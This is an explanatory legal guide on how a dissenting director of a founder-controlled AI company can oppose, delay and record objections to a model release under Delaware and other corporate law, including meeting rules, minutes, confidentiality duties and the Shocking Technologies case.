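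A rule requiring more than an ordinary majority for board action has to be in the charter or bylaws, and Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* permits it in either. On a five-person board where the founder has two allies, a rule that four directors must approve a release would let the other two block it. Mira Murati would reportedly cast five of the nine votes on a five-person board at Thinking Machines Lab. A two-thirds requirement there would mean six votes, so she would need the support of one other director. A founder who has control has little reason to agree to such a rule, so investors would probably have to obtain it during a funding round.

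An investor agreement is the hardest of these for a founder to undo. Since 2024, section 122(18) of the DGCL has expressly allowed a company to promise a stockholder not to take a specified action without that stockholder's consent. But the right belongs to the investor, who may waive it, and a director generally cannot enforce it. These agreements typically cover new shares, debt and a sale of the company. A director should check whether one also covers model releases, though it probably does not.

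### The White House accord's board committee

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Elon Musk for xAI among the signatories, so the accord covers two founder-controlled developers. Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence did not sign.

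Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, engage an outside auditor and designate an independent board committee. Under the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee oversees the teams and auditors, receives their reports and must "ensure any issues identified are remediated". That wording does not require the committee to approve a release, so it could receive an auditor's warning and ask officers to fix the problem while customers continue to use the model.

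The accord is not a law, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and a director could not ask a court to enforce it. Crowell & Moring note that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include many of the same principles. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. But the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that in December 2026 the White House said only that each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance. A company could therefore release a model before its committee has met.

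The accord may still give a dissenting director an opening. A chief executive cannot create a board committee by signing an accord, because section 141(c) gives that power to the board. Unless a suitable committee already exists, the directors must choose its members and set its powers, and a minority director can propose terms. The most useful terms would let the committee see the auditor's findings before each release and delay the release until officers have fixed any serious problem. The founder's allies can vote these terms down, but they would have to explain how the committee could get problems fixed without any power over the release. The committee's independence may also mean little if the founder's votes put all its members on the board.

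### Who can call a board meeting

A director who cannot wait for the next regular board meeting needs a special meeting. The DGCL does not specify who may call one, so that depends on the bylaws.

At venture-funded companies, the bylaws commonly let the chair, the chief executive or a stated number of directors call a board meeting, and a founder is often both chair and chief executive. If any two directors can call a meeting, the dissenter needs one colleague, who may want to hear about the release without opposing it. If the bylaws require a majority of a five-person board, the dissenter needs two colleagues, and a director with that much support may already have the votes to stop the release. Some bylaws let any one director call a meeting, and anyone joining an AI company's board should ask for that term.

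Default rules elsewhere make it easier for a minority director to call a board meeting. California's Corporations Code lets any two directors call one unless the articles or bylaws provide otherwise. Under the UK's model articles for private companies, any director can call one. In Germany, one member of the supervisory board can require the chair to convene it, and can convene it themselves if the chair does not.

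A Delaware director without this power can ask the corporate secretary to put the release on the agenda of the next regular meeting. If the secretary refuses, the director can still raise it at the meeting, since Delaware law does not require advance notice of the business at a regular meeting, though the bylaws may. But the other directors can decline to take it up. In *Lippman v. Kehoe Stenograph* (1915), the Court of Chancery recognized each director's right to be heard "upon all questions considered", but that right does not extend to choosing which questions the board considers.

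#### Refusing to sign a written consent

A director can also force a meeting by declining to sign a written consent. Start-ups often use these consents for routine matters such as stock option grants, and they must be unanimous. The director can then ask to discuss the release at the meeting as well. This is a reasonable way to start a discussion but a poor way to apply pressure, because a director who holds up urgent financing merely to gain leverage over a release risks a claim of disloyalty.

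The unanimity rule was a deliberate choice, which Laster and Zeberkiewicz trace to the major revision of Delaware's corporation statute in 1967. Ernest Folk, the law professor who reported to the revision committee, considered letting a majority of directors act by signed paper but advised against it, partly because it would weaken meetings as places where directors exchange ideas. In *Solstice Capital v. Ritz* (2004), the Court of Chancery held that even directors with a conflict of interest have to sign, so a founder cannot get around a dissenter's refusal to sign by claiming that the dissenter has a conflict.

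None of this helps if the chief executive can release the model without a board decision.

### Meetings of stockholders

Under Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*, the board or anyone the charter or bylaws authorize may call a special meeting of stockholders. Those documents seldom authorize a lone director to call one, and stockholders would not normally vote on a model release at such a meeting.

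Section 211(c) lets any director ask the Court of Chancery to order an annual meeting, at which stockholders elect the board, if the company has not held one within 30 days after the scheduled date. If the company never set a date, the director must wait until 13 months after the latest of the company's organization, its last annual meeting, or its last election of directors by written consent. Whatever shares are represented at the court-ordered meeting count as a quorum, so a founder cannot block it by staying away.

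The court may refuse even when the company has missed the deadline. The Delaware Court of Chancery refused in a suit by Mark Spanakos, a stockholder and former director of Hawk Systems. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 2020 on what it called the case's unique facts.

Suing to force an overdue annual meeting is rarely worthwhile when the founder holds a majority of the votes, because the founder would re-elect the friendly directors and might replace the dissenter. A suit is more useful if investors hold a class of stock that elects its own directors and one of those seats is empty, because they could then add a second skeptic to the board.

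### Notice, and the right to be heard

A special meeting is valid only if every director receives notice. The bylaws set the form of the notice and how far in advance it must be given. The reason for the rule comes from *Lippman*, which held that directors are entitled to hear one another's views as well as count one another's votes. The court presumed that absent directors might have changed the majority's mind. A founder therefore cannot justify excluding a dissenter by arguing that the dissenter would have been outvoted.

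The same principle applies during the meeting. Directors may meet by telephone or video only if all of them can hear one another, and Laster and Zeberkiewicz conclude that even a board majority cannot mute a colleague. Under *Lippman*, directors also cannot vote by proxy. A dissenter who is traveling cannot send an ally to argue the case, and has to join remotely or ask for another date.

Under section 229 of the DGCL, a director who attends a meeting waives any defect in the notice, unless the director attends expressly to object at the start that the meeting was not lawfully called. A director given only a few hours' notice should therefore open with that objection and ask for an adjournment. If the others go ahead, the dissenter may have to decide whether to take full part in the debate, which could weaken a later challenge to the vote.

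#### Surprise votes at regular meetings

Regular meetings offer less protection, as the removal of Allegro Development's founder shows. Eldon Klaassen started the energy-trading software company in 1984, and investors put in $40 million in 2007 and early 2008. Allegro then projected 2010 revenue of $85 million but took in less than $35 million. By mid-October 2012, the other four directors had decided to replace Klaassen as chief executive. They held two preparatory calls and had lawyers draft the resolution, but did not warn him because they worried about how he would react while he still had access to the company's bank accounts and intellectual property. One of them also gave him a false reason for the general counsel's presence. At the regular meeting on November 1, they sent him out of the room, called him back and removed him.

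In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* (Jacobs, 2014), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the outcome. Directors are not entitled to notice of a regular meeting, so they are not entitled to notice of particular agenda items either, unless the bylaws provide for it. Klaassen's lack of notice of the earlier discussions did not matter, because the four directors took no official action until November 1.

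In this case the rule helped directors act against a founder, but a founder could use it too. The founder and two allies could agree on a release by phone and put it to a vote at the next regular meeting without warning the dissenter. A dissenter can propose a bylaw requiring an agenda in advance and, if that fails, should come to every regular meeting ready to argue about the release.

The duty of care limits surprise votes to some extent. Jacobs noted that it may restrict what directors can do at a regular meeting, citing *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), where the Delaware Supreme Court found that directors had approved a merger without adequately informing themselves and refused to count what they learned afterward. A dissenter could make a similar argument if the board approves a release without seeing the evaluation results. The comparison is imperfect because the statute requires a board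 to decide on a merger but not on a model release.

#### Void and voidable decisions

A void decision never has legal effect, while a voidable one stands unless a court sets it aside. The court may refuse to do so because of how the person complaining has behaved. In the lower-court ruling in *Klaassen*, Laster held that a board's decision is void if the company did not give notice as its bylaws require. If the company followed the bylaws but the lack of notice was still unfair, the decision is only voidable. On appeal, Jacobs neither approved nor rejected this test, but he held that board action is voidable if it breaches an equitable rule, such as the rule against deceiving a fellow director.

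Suppose the bylaws require 24 hours' notice of a special meeting. Under Laster's test, a vote on three hours' notice is void. If the founder gives 25 hours' notice but picks a time when the dissenter will be on a plane, the vote is voidable at most.

In *Moore Business Forms v. Cordant Holdings* (1998), a board passed a resolution at a special meeting without notifying one director, then tried to ratify it at a second meeting that he attended. The court held that the board could not ratify the resolution. Laster and Zeberkiewicz report that sections 204 and 205 of the DGCL now provide ways to ratify defective acts, including acts that breached the bylaws, so a company has a better chance of ratifying such a resolution today.

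Klaassen lost because he had acquiesced, meaning he had acted as though he accepted his removal. He helped his successor settle in, negotiated a consulting agreement, and signed a written consent that took the successor off the audit committee because the successor was now an employee. He also waited seven months after the vote to sue. His private intentions did not matter. A director who considers a release vote unfair should object in writing immediately and not sign papers that treat the decision as valid.

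Outright deception can still undo a vote at a regular meeting. In a dispute at QLess, a maker of queue-management software, the Delaware Court of Chancery found affirmative deception. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld that finding in 2021 but denied that the lower court had created a notice requirement for regular meetings. Directors may therefore be allowed to keep quiet about a planned vote but not to lie about it. Morris James notes that the Supreme Court did not address whether the deceived director, who represented preferred stockholders, might have lost the right to object by staying after realizing what was happening. The court also left open whether deception can ever be serious enough to make a vote void.

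### Committees that leave out one director

A founder's allies can also give the decision to a committee that excludes the dissenter. Section 141(c) lets the board choose a committee's members and delegate most of its powers to them. The statute's exceptions do not cover a model release, so a five-person board could let a committee of the other four directors decide every release.

Such a committee is easy to create in Delaware. At companies incorporated since July 1996, an ordinary board vote is enough, so if four directors attend a meeting of a seven-seat board, three of them can set one up. California requires a majority of all authorized seats, as *The Case of the Insufficient Majority* explains, so the same board would need four votes.

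Delaware courts test directors' actions twice, first against the statute and then in equity, the body of law that judges use to prevent unfair uses of a legal power. A committee that leaves out one director can therefore comply with the statute and still fail in equity. In 2014, Laster and Zeberkiewicz described the equitable limits on an "all but one" committee as largely uncharted. They asked how long a board could keep such a committee, and whether the full board could hold a perfunctory vote after the committee had done all the deliberating. They thought a court would first consider the committee's purpose and the board's reason for excluding the director.

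Most decisions that favor excluding a director involve one with a personal stake. Disney's board discussed dismissing the company's president, Michael Ovitz, without him present, although he was also a director. General Motors' directors insisted that Ross Perot stay away from their vote on buying back securities from a company he controlled, and the court found nothing improper in that. Thinking a model is dangerous doesn't give a director such a stake, though funding a rival laboratory does. Exclusion is harder to judge when the other directors suspect a colleague of planning to leak the evaluation results. They could say they are protecting the company, but without evidence they may only be silencing a critic.

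By the same reasoning, a board could probably exclude the rival's backer from discussions of an unreleased model. It would have more trouble defending a permanent committee that takes over all safety decisions because one director asks unwelcome questions. The dissenter can ask that the full board receive the committee's papers and hold its own discussion before any release. If the other directors refuse, their refusal may help show a court that they formed the committee to avoid the dissenter's questions.

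### Challenging a vote in court

Jason Kalisman, the Morgans Hotel Group director who received 462 pages on a Friday and lost the vote on Saturday, obtained an injunction. On May 14, 2013, Laster barred the defendants from carrying out any resolution from the Saturday meeting, citing "inadequate notice and other process failures". Laster and Zeberkiewicz report that the order would last until trial or until the board decided on the deal at a properly noticed meeting. Laster added that directors might change their minds if they had time to study some 400 pages, but that they were free to approve the deal again.

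The injunction came 45 days after the vote, which would often be too late for a model release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but no court order can retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. The dissenter would have to sue within days and ask for a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban issued before a full hearing. Courts generally require a plausible claim and a threat of harm that money could not repair.

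Blocking the board's resolution also achieves nothing if the chief executive can release the model without one. The dissenter's position is much stronger if the company's bylaws or board resolutions require board approval, because then nobody has authority to release the model without a valid vote.

A director can also challenge who took part in the vote. Section 225 of the DGCL, as reproduced on the legal website Counsel Stack, lets any director ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether another person validly holds office as a director or officer. If a release passed by one vote and the court found that a director who voted for it was invalidly appointed, the dissenter might have grounds to contest the approval.

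#### Suing on the company's behalf

A claim that directors harmed the company by approving a reckless release belongs to the company. If the board will not bring it, someone else has to sue on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court held that being a director does not give a person standing to bring one.

Richard Schoon, a director of Troy Corporation chosen by a large stockholder, brought a derivative suit accusing his fellow directors of breaching their duties. His demand for company documents had failed two years earlier. The court held that the legislature could let directors bring derivative suits but had not done so, and that judges would make an exception only to avoid a "complete failure of justice". It found no such failure in his case because the stockholder could sue instead.

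A director designated by an investor may be able to rely on that investor to sue. A director who owns stock can sue as a stockholder, but faces the same obstacles as any stockholder, including, at SpaceX, a 3% ownership threshold. An independent director with no shares has to find a stockholder willing to sue.

By contrast, section 720 of New York's Business Corporation Law lets a director sue other directors and officers on the company's behalf for misconduct. Because of the internal-affairs rule, this would seldom help a director of a Delaware company, even if the company's main office is in New York.

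### When the objection is to the release itself

Even a plaintiff with standing would find it hard to challenge the decision to release a model. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed they were serving the company. To overcome that presumption, the plaintiff needs evidence of a problem such as a conflict of interest, a failure to look at the available information or a knowing violation of the law. The judge does not review whether the directors assessed the model's risks correctly.

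Suppose the directors receive the full red-team report a week ahead, listen to the dissenter for an hour and vote four to one for release. A court would be very unlikely to intervene, however alarming the report. If the founder instead withholds the report, gives two hours' notice when the bylaws require 24, and wins by the same margin, the dissenter has a good case for a new vote. The founder can still win the new vote.

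A new vote can still be useful. The delay might allow time for another round of testing or for an investor to become concerned, and directors who have since read the report may vote differently. A director whose real objection is to the model can realistically aim for a delay or changed votes. The best use of the procedural rights is to give the people who will vote specific evidence and request something the founder's allies could accept, such as postponing the release until the company has completed one named test.

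## Voting against the release and recording the reasons

A director who expects to lose the vote can still make sure the company's records show who opposed the release and why. Section 142 of the DGCL requires one officer, usually the corporate secretary, to record what happens at board meetings, but it does not specify how detailed the minutes must be or require them to include a director's reasons. Minutes often note only that the board discussed and approved a proposal, so a dissenter has to ask for their vote and reasons to be included.

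### Getting the dissent into the minutes

At the meeting, the director should vote against the release aloud, give the main reasons and ask the secretary to record both. A short written statement makes this easier, because the secretary can copy it into the minutes or attach it. The director should send it to the other directors before the meeting, while it might still change a vote.

On the day of the vote, the director should send the secretary a letter or email that identifies the decision, says how they voted and why, and asks for the message to be filed with the minutes. The director can send this without anyone's approval. The secretary normally circulates draft minutes for the board to approve at its next meeting. If the draft omits the dissent, or reduces it to "a director asked about safety", the director should reply with the missing words. If the secretary does not add them, the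 director can propose the correction at the meeting, but the founder's allies can vote it down.

If an officer approves the release without a board vote, the director can send the same letter to the whole board and raise the matter at the next meeting, where the minutes can record the objection.

### Where silence counts as agreement

Many states have adopted some version of section 8.24(d) of the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state corporation laws. The South Dakota Legislature's *Director presence assent to action taken* follows its wording. A director who is present when the board acts counts as having assented unless:

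- the director objects at the start of the meeting, or promptly on arrival, to holding it or doing business there;
- the minutes record the director's dissent or abstention; or
- the director gives written notice of the dissent or abstention to the person chairing the meeting before it ends, or to the company immediately afterward.

Read literally, this means the law treats a director who voted no as having agreed if the minutes state only that the board approved the release and the director sent no written notice. By the time the draft minutes arrive, it is probably too late to give notice "immediately" after the meeting, so the director has good reason to send the letter on the day of the vote.

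The Washington State Legislature has enacted a similar rule, but other states' rules differ. Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Presumption of assent* (2023) mentions a recorded vote against the proposal as well as a dissent or abstention. The 2005 edition of *Maryland Corporations and Associations Section 2-410* required a director to announce the dissent at the meeting. If the dissent was not in the minutes or filed before the meeting ended, the director had to send it by certified mail within 24 hours. The Michigan Legislature's *Presumption of concurrence by director in corporation action; effect of dissent* (1972) applies only to decisions listed in another section, chiefly improper payments to stockholders and loans to insiders.

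Delaware has no general presumption of assent. Section 174 of the DGCL makes directors personally liable for unlawful dividends and stock purchases, but a director who dissented or was absent can escape that liability by having the dissent entered in the minute book at the time, or immediately after learning of the decision. No comparable provision covers a model release, so a Delaware director who opposed one is not treated as having supported it because the minutes omit the objection. But the director may have to prove the objection years later, when memories differ, and having it entered in the minute book promptly, as under section 174, is an easy way to preserve the proof.

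### Abstaining or staying away

Under section 141(b) of the DGCL, a board decision normally needs the votes of a majority of the directors present, so an abstention has the same effect on the count as a vote against. Suppose a founder and two allies hold three of the five seats on a board. If all five directors attend and one ally abstains, the release gets two votes out of five and fails. If the other two directors stay away and the ally still abstains, those two votes are a majority of the three directors present, and the release passes.

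Abstaining can still be legally worse than voting no. The Model Act treats a recorded abstention like a dissent, but section 316 of California's Corporations Code treats a director who attends and abstains as having approved certain improper payments and loans. Delaware's section 174 mentions directors who dissented or were absent, but not those who abstained. In the *Tri-Star Pictures* litigation (1995), the Delaware Court of Chancery declined to hold that abstaining always protects a director, since a director can influence a decision without voting on it.

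Missing the meeting does not reliably protect a director either. New Jersey law, for example, presumes that an absent director agreed to a decision unless the director files a dissent within a reasonable time after learning of it.

Abstaining makes most sense for a director with a conflict of interest, such as a stake in a rival developer. A director who has not seen enough evidence to decide should propose postponing the vote. If the others refuse, the director can vote against the release and cite the lack of evidence as the reason.

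### What a recorded dissent protects against

Delaware courts judge directors individually. In *Emerging Communications* (2004), a controlling shareholder had bought the rest of the company, and the Court of Chancery held only some of the directors who approved the deal liable, because they differed in what they knew and in their ties to the controller. A director who voted against a release is therefore unlikely to be liable for the decision to release it.

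The directors who voted for the release may not be liable either. Section 102(b)(7) of the DGCL lets a charter exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies' charters do so. The exemption does not cover bad faith or knowing violations of the law. A recorded dissent is therefore most useful if someone later claims that the board knew the release would break a safety law.

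#### When objecting is not enough

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981) is the best-known discussion of how much a director must do about colleagues' misconduct. Lillian Pritchard was a director of her family's reinsurance broker, a firm that passes money between insurance companies, and she was its largest stockholder, with 48% of the shares. Her two sons, also directors, took clients' money and recorded it as loans. One of them had ordered that nobody else receive the financial statements, and the minutes contained no discussion of the loans. The trial court entered a judgment of more than $10 million against her estate. The Supreme Court upheld her liability because she should have obtained and read the statements, which showed what her sons were doing.

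In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank*, the director, Pritchard, had never objected. The court said that a director who tries to persuade the others and records a dissent will avoid liability in many, if not most, cases. But a director who discovers illegal conduct must object and then resign if the company does not correct it, although resigning can sometimes create liability too. The director may also need to consult a lawyer or take reasonable steps to stop the other directors, such as threatening to sue. The court cited *Selheimer v. Manganese Corp.* (1966), a Pennsylvania case in which a minority director avoided liability after complaining to management, threatening a lawsuit and organizing a stockholders' committee.

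This further duty depends on whether the release would be illegal. A recorded dissent will usually be enough if the release is lawful, even if the director considers it reckless. It may not be enough if a state law requires the company to follow its frontier safety framework and the test results show that the release would violate that framework.

*Francis* is also only a rough guide for a Delaware director. The court applied an ordinary negligence standard, which is stricter than Delaware's, and the firm held other people's money much as a bank does. *The Story of Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (Kesten and Kraakman, 2025) criticizes the decision as bad law built on a good story. The court held Pritchard liable only after finding that her negligence had contributed to the losses. The trial judge thought her sons could hardly have resisted "any moderately firm objection". A founder who controls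 the board can easily resist one, so it would be harder to prove that a minority director could have prevented the harm by doing more.

#### Oversight after the release

A dissenter still has to help oversee the model once it is in use. Under Delaware cases beginning with *Caremark* (1996), directors must make a good-faith effort to maintain a system that brings serious risks to the board's attention, and they must not ignore its warnings. A dissenter can ask for incident reports one week and one month after the release, and ask management to say in advance what would lead it to withdraw the model. A director who predicted a particular kind of misuse and then ignored reports of it would be in a worse position than one who had never expected it.

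### Why minutes matter more since 2025

*Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, by Holmes, Crough and colleagues, explains that Delaware's 2025 amendments left minutes and board papers open to stockholders' inspection but made emails harder to obtain. An investor who later examines the release is therefore much more likely to see an objection in the minutes than one the director emailed to the founder.

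Stockholders can inspect the board's material for a decision, which should include a statement that the director sends to the whole board before the vote. If the director sends the statement afterward, the company could argue that it is ordinary correspondence, unless the secretary files it with the minutes.

Stockholders who suspect wrongdoing do not need much evidence to start an inspection. In a July 2025 case about Amazon, the Delaware Supreme Court called the standard the "lowest possible burden of proof". Earlier that year, in a case about Paramount, Laster held that news articles based on anonymous sources could meet it. Both cases concerned demands made before the amendments, but Holmes and colleagues expect inspection to remain useful to stockholders. A credible news report that an AI company's officers had hidden test results from its board might therefore be enough for stockholders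 to obtain the minutes.

Detailed minutes can also help the directors who voted for the release. If a stockholder sues after an inspection, the company can ask the court to consider the whole of each document it produced, not just the passages in the complaint. Minutes showing that the board spent an hour on the dissenter's evidence before voting would support the majority's claim that it acted carefully. This is one reason Holmes and colleagues, lawyers at Vinson & Elkins, advise companies to keep detailed minutes and attach important board papers. Another is that thin minutes strengthen a stockholder's argument for seeing emails. A dissenter can use both points to persuade a reluctant secretary.

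### What to write

A useful dissent identifies the test result the director relied on, the threshold that applies and the safeguard that is missing. It also sets out what would change the director's vote, so that the other directors have something to agree to. An invented example:

> I vote against releasing the model on May 14. The red-team report of May 2 (pages 11 to 14) shows that testers got past the biological-misuse filter in 9 of 60 attempts, or 15%. Our safety framework requires a rate below 5%. Management plans to screen customers' accounts, but nobody has tested whether screening reduces the rate. I will vote for release if the same team repeats the test with screening in place, makes at least 300 attempts, and succeeds in no more than 8. The team estimates that this would take ten days. I ask the secretary to include this statement in the minutes.

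Another director can check every claim in this statement against the report. They can also see that the dissenter is asking the company to delay the release by ten days, not to abandon the model.

A test with few attempts can produce a reassuring result by chance. If the testers got past the filter twice in 60 attempts, the measured failure rate would be 3.3%, below the threshold. But a filter that fails 10% of the time would allow two or fewer successes in about one such test out of 20. With 300 attempts, a filter that fails 5% of the time would have less than a one-in-20 chance of allowing eight or fewer successes.

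The dissent should cite the red-team report by date and page, without describing how the testers defeated the filter. Stockholders and their lawyers may eventually read the minutes, which should not contain a working method for getting past the safeguards.

### The costs of a written warning

If the model later harms someone, the victim's lawyers can usually demand the minutes in a lawsuit against the company. A recorded dissent that predicted the harm would help them show that the company knew about the risk, which may increase the damages. Attorney-client privilege would probably not protect the dissent, because an objection to a business decision is not a request for legal advice, even if the director copies the general counsel.

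Writing the warning down is not disloyal. Directors owe the company their honest judgment, and a warning before the release gives the board a chance to avoid the harm. But careless wording can hurt the company for no benefit. The board can use a fact such as "testers succeeded in 9 of 60 attempts", but the director may not be able to support a legal conclusion such as "this release is criminally reckless". A director who thinks the release is illegal should ask the company's lawyers for advice in a separate message.

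A specific warning that cites a test result contradicting management's reports also makes it harder for the other directors to defend relying on those reports. This may persuade a hesitant director to support a delay, but the founder's allies may resent having the warning on record.

Laster and Zeberkiewicz warn that a majority may discount a colleague's views once it sees that colleague as a dissident. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation, a tendency to think less of an idea because it comes from an opponent. The extra test may have a better chance of approval if a director on good terms with the founder proposes it. The dissent should not include threats to sue, because the director could then lose access to the company's legal advice.

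### Whether dissent changes anything

The most detailed evidence comes from China, where listed companies have had to disclose since 2004 how their independent directors vote and why. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) covers 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director abstained or voted against. Of these, 92% passed. Usually only one director dissented, and dissent of any kind occurred at about 0.6% of board meetings.

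The 92% figure probably understates directors' influence, because it leaves out proposals that managers never made for fear of opposition. Directors in their second and final term were more likely to dissent than first-term colleagues voting on the same proposal, but this difference disappeared when the researchers compared directors across companies. The researchers attribute this to managers avoiding putting weak proposals to boards whose members are ready to object.

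When a company disclosed a dissent, its stock price fell by an average of 2.0% to 2.6% around the announcement. New bank loans, which averaged 26.7% of a company's assets, fell by 4.9 percentage points over the following year compared with similar companies. Regulators were also more likely to penalize the company, though Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some directors may have dissented because they expected an investigation.

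The results for dissenters were mixed. Companies reappointed 44.6% of them, compared with 55.6% of directors who had not dissented, and 10.7% left before their term ended, compared with 7.1%. But over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more board seats at other companies than colleagues on the same board. When regulators penalized a company, they sanctioned 43.9% of its independent directors, but dissenting reduced a director's estimated risk to about 31%. Directors whose colleagues had dissented also seemed to get some protection, though the evidence for this was weaker.

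The high passage rate probably carries over to a founder-controlled US company. Many of the Chinese companies also had a dominant stockholder, and dissent was rarer where the largest stockholder owned more. The effects on investors and lenders carry over much less well, because they depended on the dissents being published. US companies do not normally disclose how individual directors vote, so outsiders may never learn of a dissent at a private AI developer. A dissent in China also almost always led the securities regulator to investigate, and no US agency has a comparable practice. Most of the Chinese disputes concerned acquisitions, deals with insiders, accounting or appointments, which bear directly on whether investors can trust management with their money. Investors might react differently to a dispute about a model's safety, especially if they expected the release to be profitable.

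In *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied the minutes of private board discussions at 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. Directors disagreed with the chief executive at about 2% of meetings, according to Jiang and colleagues. But boards asked for more information or an update on about 8% of the issues they discussed, so they questioned management far more often than they opposed it.

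The Israeli sample is small, and a government that owns part of a company may behave very differently from a founder who runs one. Still, directors who would never vote against a founder may be willing to ask for another test. A dissenter can therefore begin by proposing that the board wait for a specific result, and vote against the release only if that proposal fails. The minutes will then show that the majority rejected a limited delay as well as overruling the objection.

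## What a director may tell stockholders, advisers and the public

A director who has lost the vote may want to take the objection outside the boardroom, perhaps to investors whose money the founder needs or to the people the model could harm. Delaware judges have given sitting directors considerable freedom to criticize board decisions when speaking to stockholders, but directors have much less freedom to reveal confidential information, such as an evaluation result or a release date. In practice it can be hard to criticize a decision without revealing such information, since people listen to a director's opinion of a model largely because they assume the director has seen the evidence.

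### The duty to keep company information confidential

The duty of confidentiality follows from the duty of loyalty. A director receives the company's information to serve the company and may not use it for any other purpose. Egan (2016), in *Dissident Director Who Harms Corporation to Further Personal Objectives Violates Duty of Loyalty*, states that a director may not use confidential information, or disclose it to third parties, for personal gain without the other directors' authorization.

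A director owes the company a duty of confidentiality even without signing a confidentiality agreement. In *Henshaw v. American Cement* (1969), the Court of Chancery refused to make a director sign one before he inspected the company's records, because he already owed that duty.

Broadly, information is confidential if the company keeps it from outsiders and disclosing it could harm the company. At an AI developer, that would normally include test results for an unreleased model, weaknesses in its safeguards, the planned release date and what directors said at a meeting. A director can quote the company's published safety framework to anyone.

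#### Signed agreements and board policies

Many companies restate the duty of confidentiality in a policy or ask directors to sign an agreement. If a director discloses something a signed agreement covers, the company can sue for breach of contract without proving disloyalty. The agreement may also continue after the director leaves and require the director to pay the company's legal costs. A board policy is weaker because a majority can adopt it over the dissenter's objection, but a court might treat breaching it as evidence of disloyalty.

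A director has good reason to read such a document skeptically, because a broad draft might cover everything the director learns in office and require the board's permission to consult a lawyer. It might also forbid "disparaging" the company, which would restrict opinions as well as secrets. At a founder-controlled company, these terms would let the founder's allies decide what the dissenter may say.

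A director who is willing to sign a confidentiality agreement can ask for exceptions for public information and for any disclosure that the law requires or protects, including a report to the authorities. The director can also ask to be allowed to share information with their own lawyer and technical expert, and with named people at the investor that chose the director. A director who only wants to see records can offer a written promise to respect the existing duty of confidentiality, as John Schnatter did at Papa John's.

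### Shocking Technologies and the limits of dissent

In *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael* (Noble, 2012), the Court of Chancery considered how far a dissenting director could go in opposing the board. Shocking Technologies was a California start-up developing materials to protect electronic devices from static discharge. Its revenue was less than $300,000 in 2011, and it needed investors' cash to survive. Simon Michael, a hedge fund manager, joined the board in 2009. The investors he represented had put in about 60% of the company's capital, but they could choose only one of its six directors.

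In August 2011 Lex Kosowsky, the founder and chief executive, asked for 1.25 million stock options, double his previous year's award. Michael objected, but two other directors sided with Kosowsky, and Michael concluded that Kosowsky dominated them. Noble thought that conclusion rash, since directors can agree with a chief executive and still be independent. Michael wanted a second board seat for his investors. In an email to one of them, he described a "big Stick" strategy and predicted that Kosowsky would throw a fit and then "compromise to keep the company funded".

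Michael called a stockholders' meeting for November 28, where he argued that Kosowsky controlled the board and that management was driving away important partners. He also lobbied Paul Dickinson of Littelfuse, an electronics firm that could invest $3 million in the company under warrants (rights to buy stock at a set price) expiring on December 5. The company had no other plan for raising cash. Although people close to the company thought two other investors were still interested, Michael told Dickinson that Littelfuse was the only likely one and urged him to use that leverage to get better terms. Littelfuse exercised its warrants anyway.

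#### Why the judge found Michael disloyal

Noble found that Michael had breached his duty of loyalty by trying to cut off money that the company needed to survive and by giving confidential information to a party bargaining against it. Michael said he wanted to improve the company's governance. The judge accepted that this was part of his motive, along with a desire for more power, but held that good intentions could not outweigh the serious harm Michael could foresee. The judge added that even entirely unselfish motives might have made no difference.

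Haas notes in *Delaware Court Finds Dissident Director Breached Duty of Loyalty* that this was an unusual kind of disloyalty because Michael had not dealt with the company for his own profit, as in the classic case. The classification matters because the usual charter exemption from damages does not cover disloyalty.

#### What Michael was free to do

The company also complained about what Michael had said at the stockholders' meeting. Noble rejected the complaint, even though some of Michael's claims may have been wrong, because courts are poorly placed to settle such debates. A board majority, he wrote, "may not muzzle a minority board member" because it dislikes what she says. Criticizing the majority is not the same as attacking the company, and a dissenter has "significant freedom" to challenge the majority's decisions and share concerns with other stockholders. But an internal disagreement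 does not generally entitle the dissenter to release confidential information.

The judge also used this distinction to decide damages. Littelfuse had considered investing another $10 million to $15 million in December, and the open conflict at the stockholders' meeting helped discourage Dickinson. The judge treated that as an unfortunate result of legitimate debate. Littelfuse invested $10 million in April 2012, on terms more favorable to itself, but by then it had learned on its own how weak the company's position was. The company therefore recovered nothing for the breach.

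By the same reasoning, an AI company's director who criticizes a release at a stockholders' meeting is not disloyal merely because an investor then holds back. But showing that investor a secret red-team report in order to stop a funding round could be disloyal.

Noble also refused to make Michael pay the company's legal fees, partly because a majority could use the threat of fees to intimidate an annoying colleague into silence. An earlier ruling had dismissed a claim asking the court to remove Michael from the board (Rennie, 2012, *Court Dismisses Claim Seeking Removal of Director Based Upon Inherent Equitable Powers of Court*), but he still had to defend himself through a full trial.

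#### The 2015 order vacating the decision

The Court of Chancery took the unusual step of vacating the decision on May 29, 2015. It acted under its Rule 60, according to an update to *No damages proven for breach of fiduciary duty by director by leaking data* (2012).

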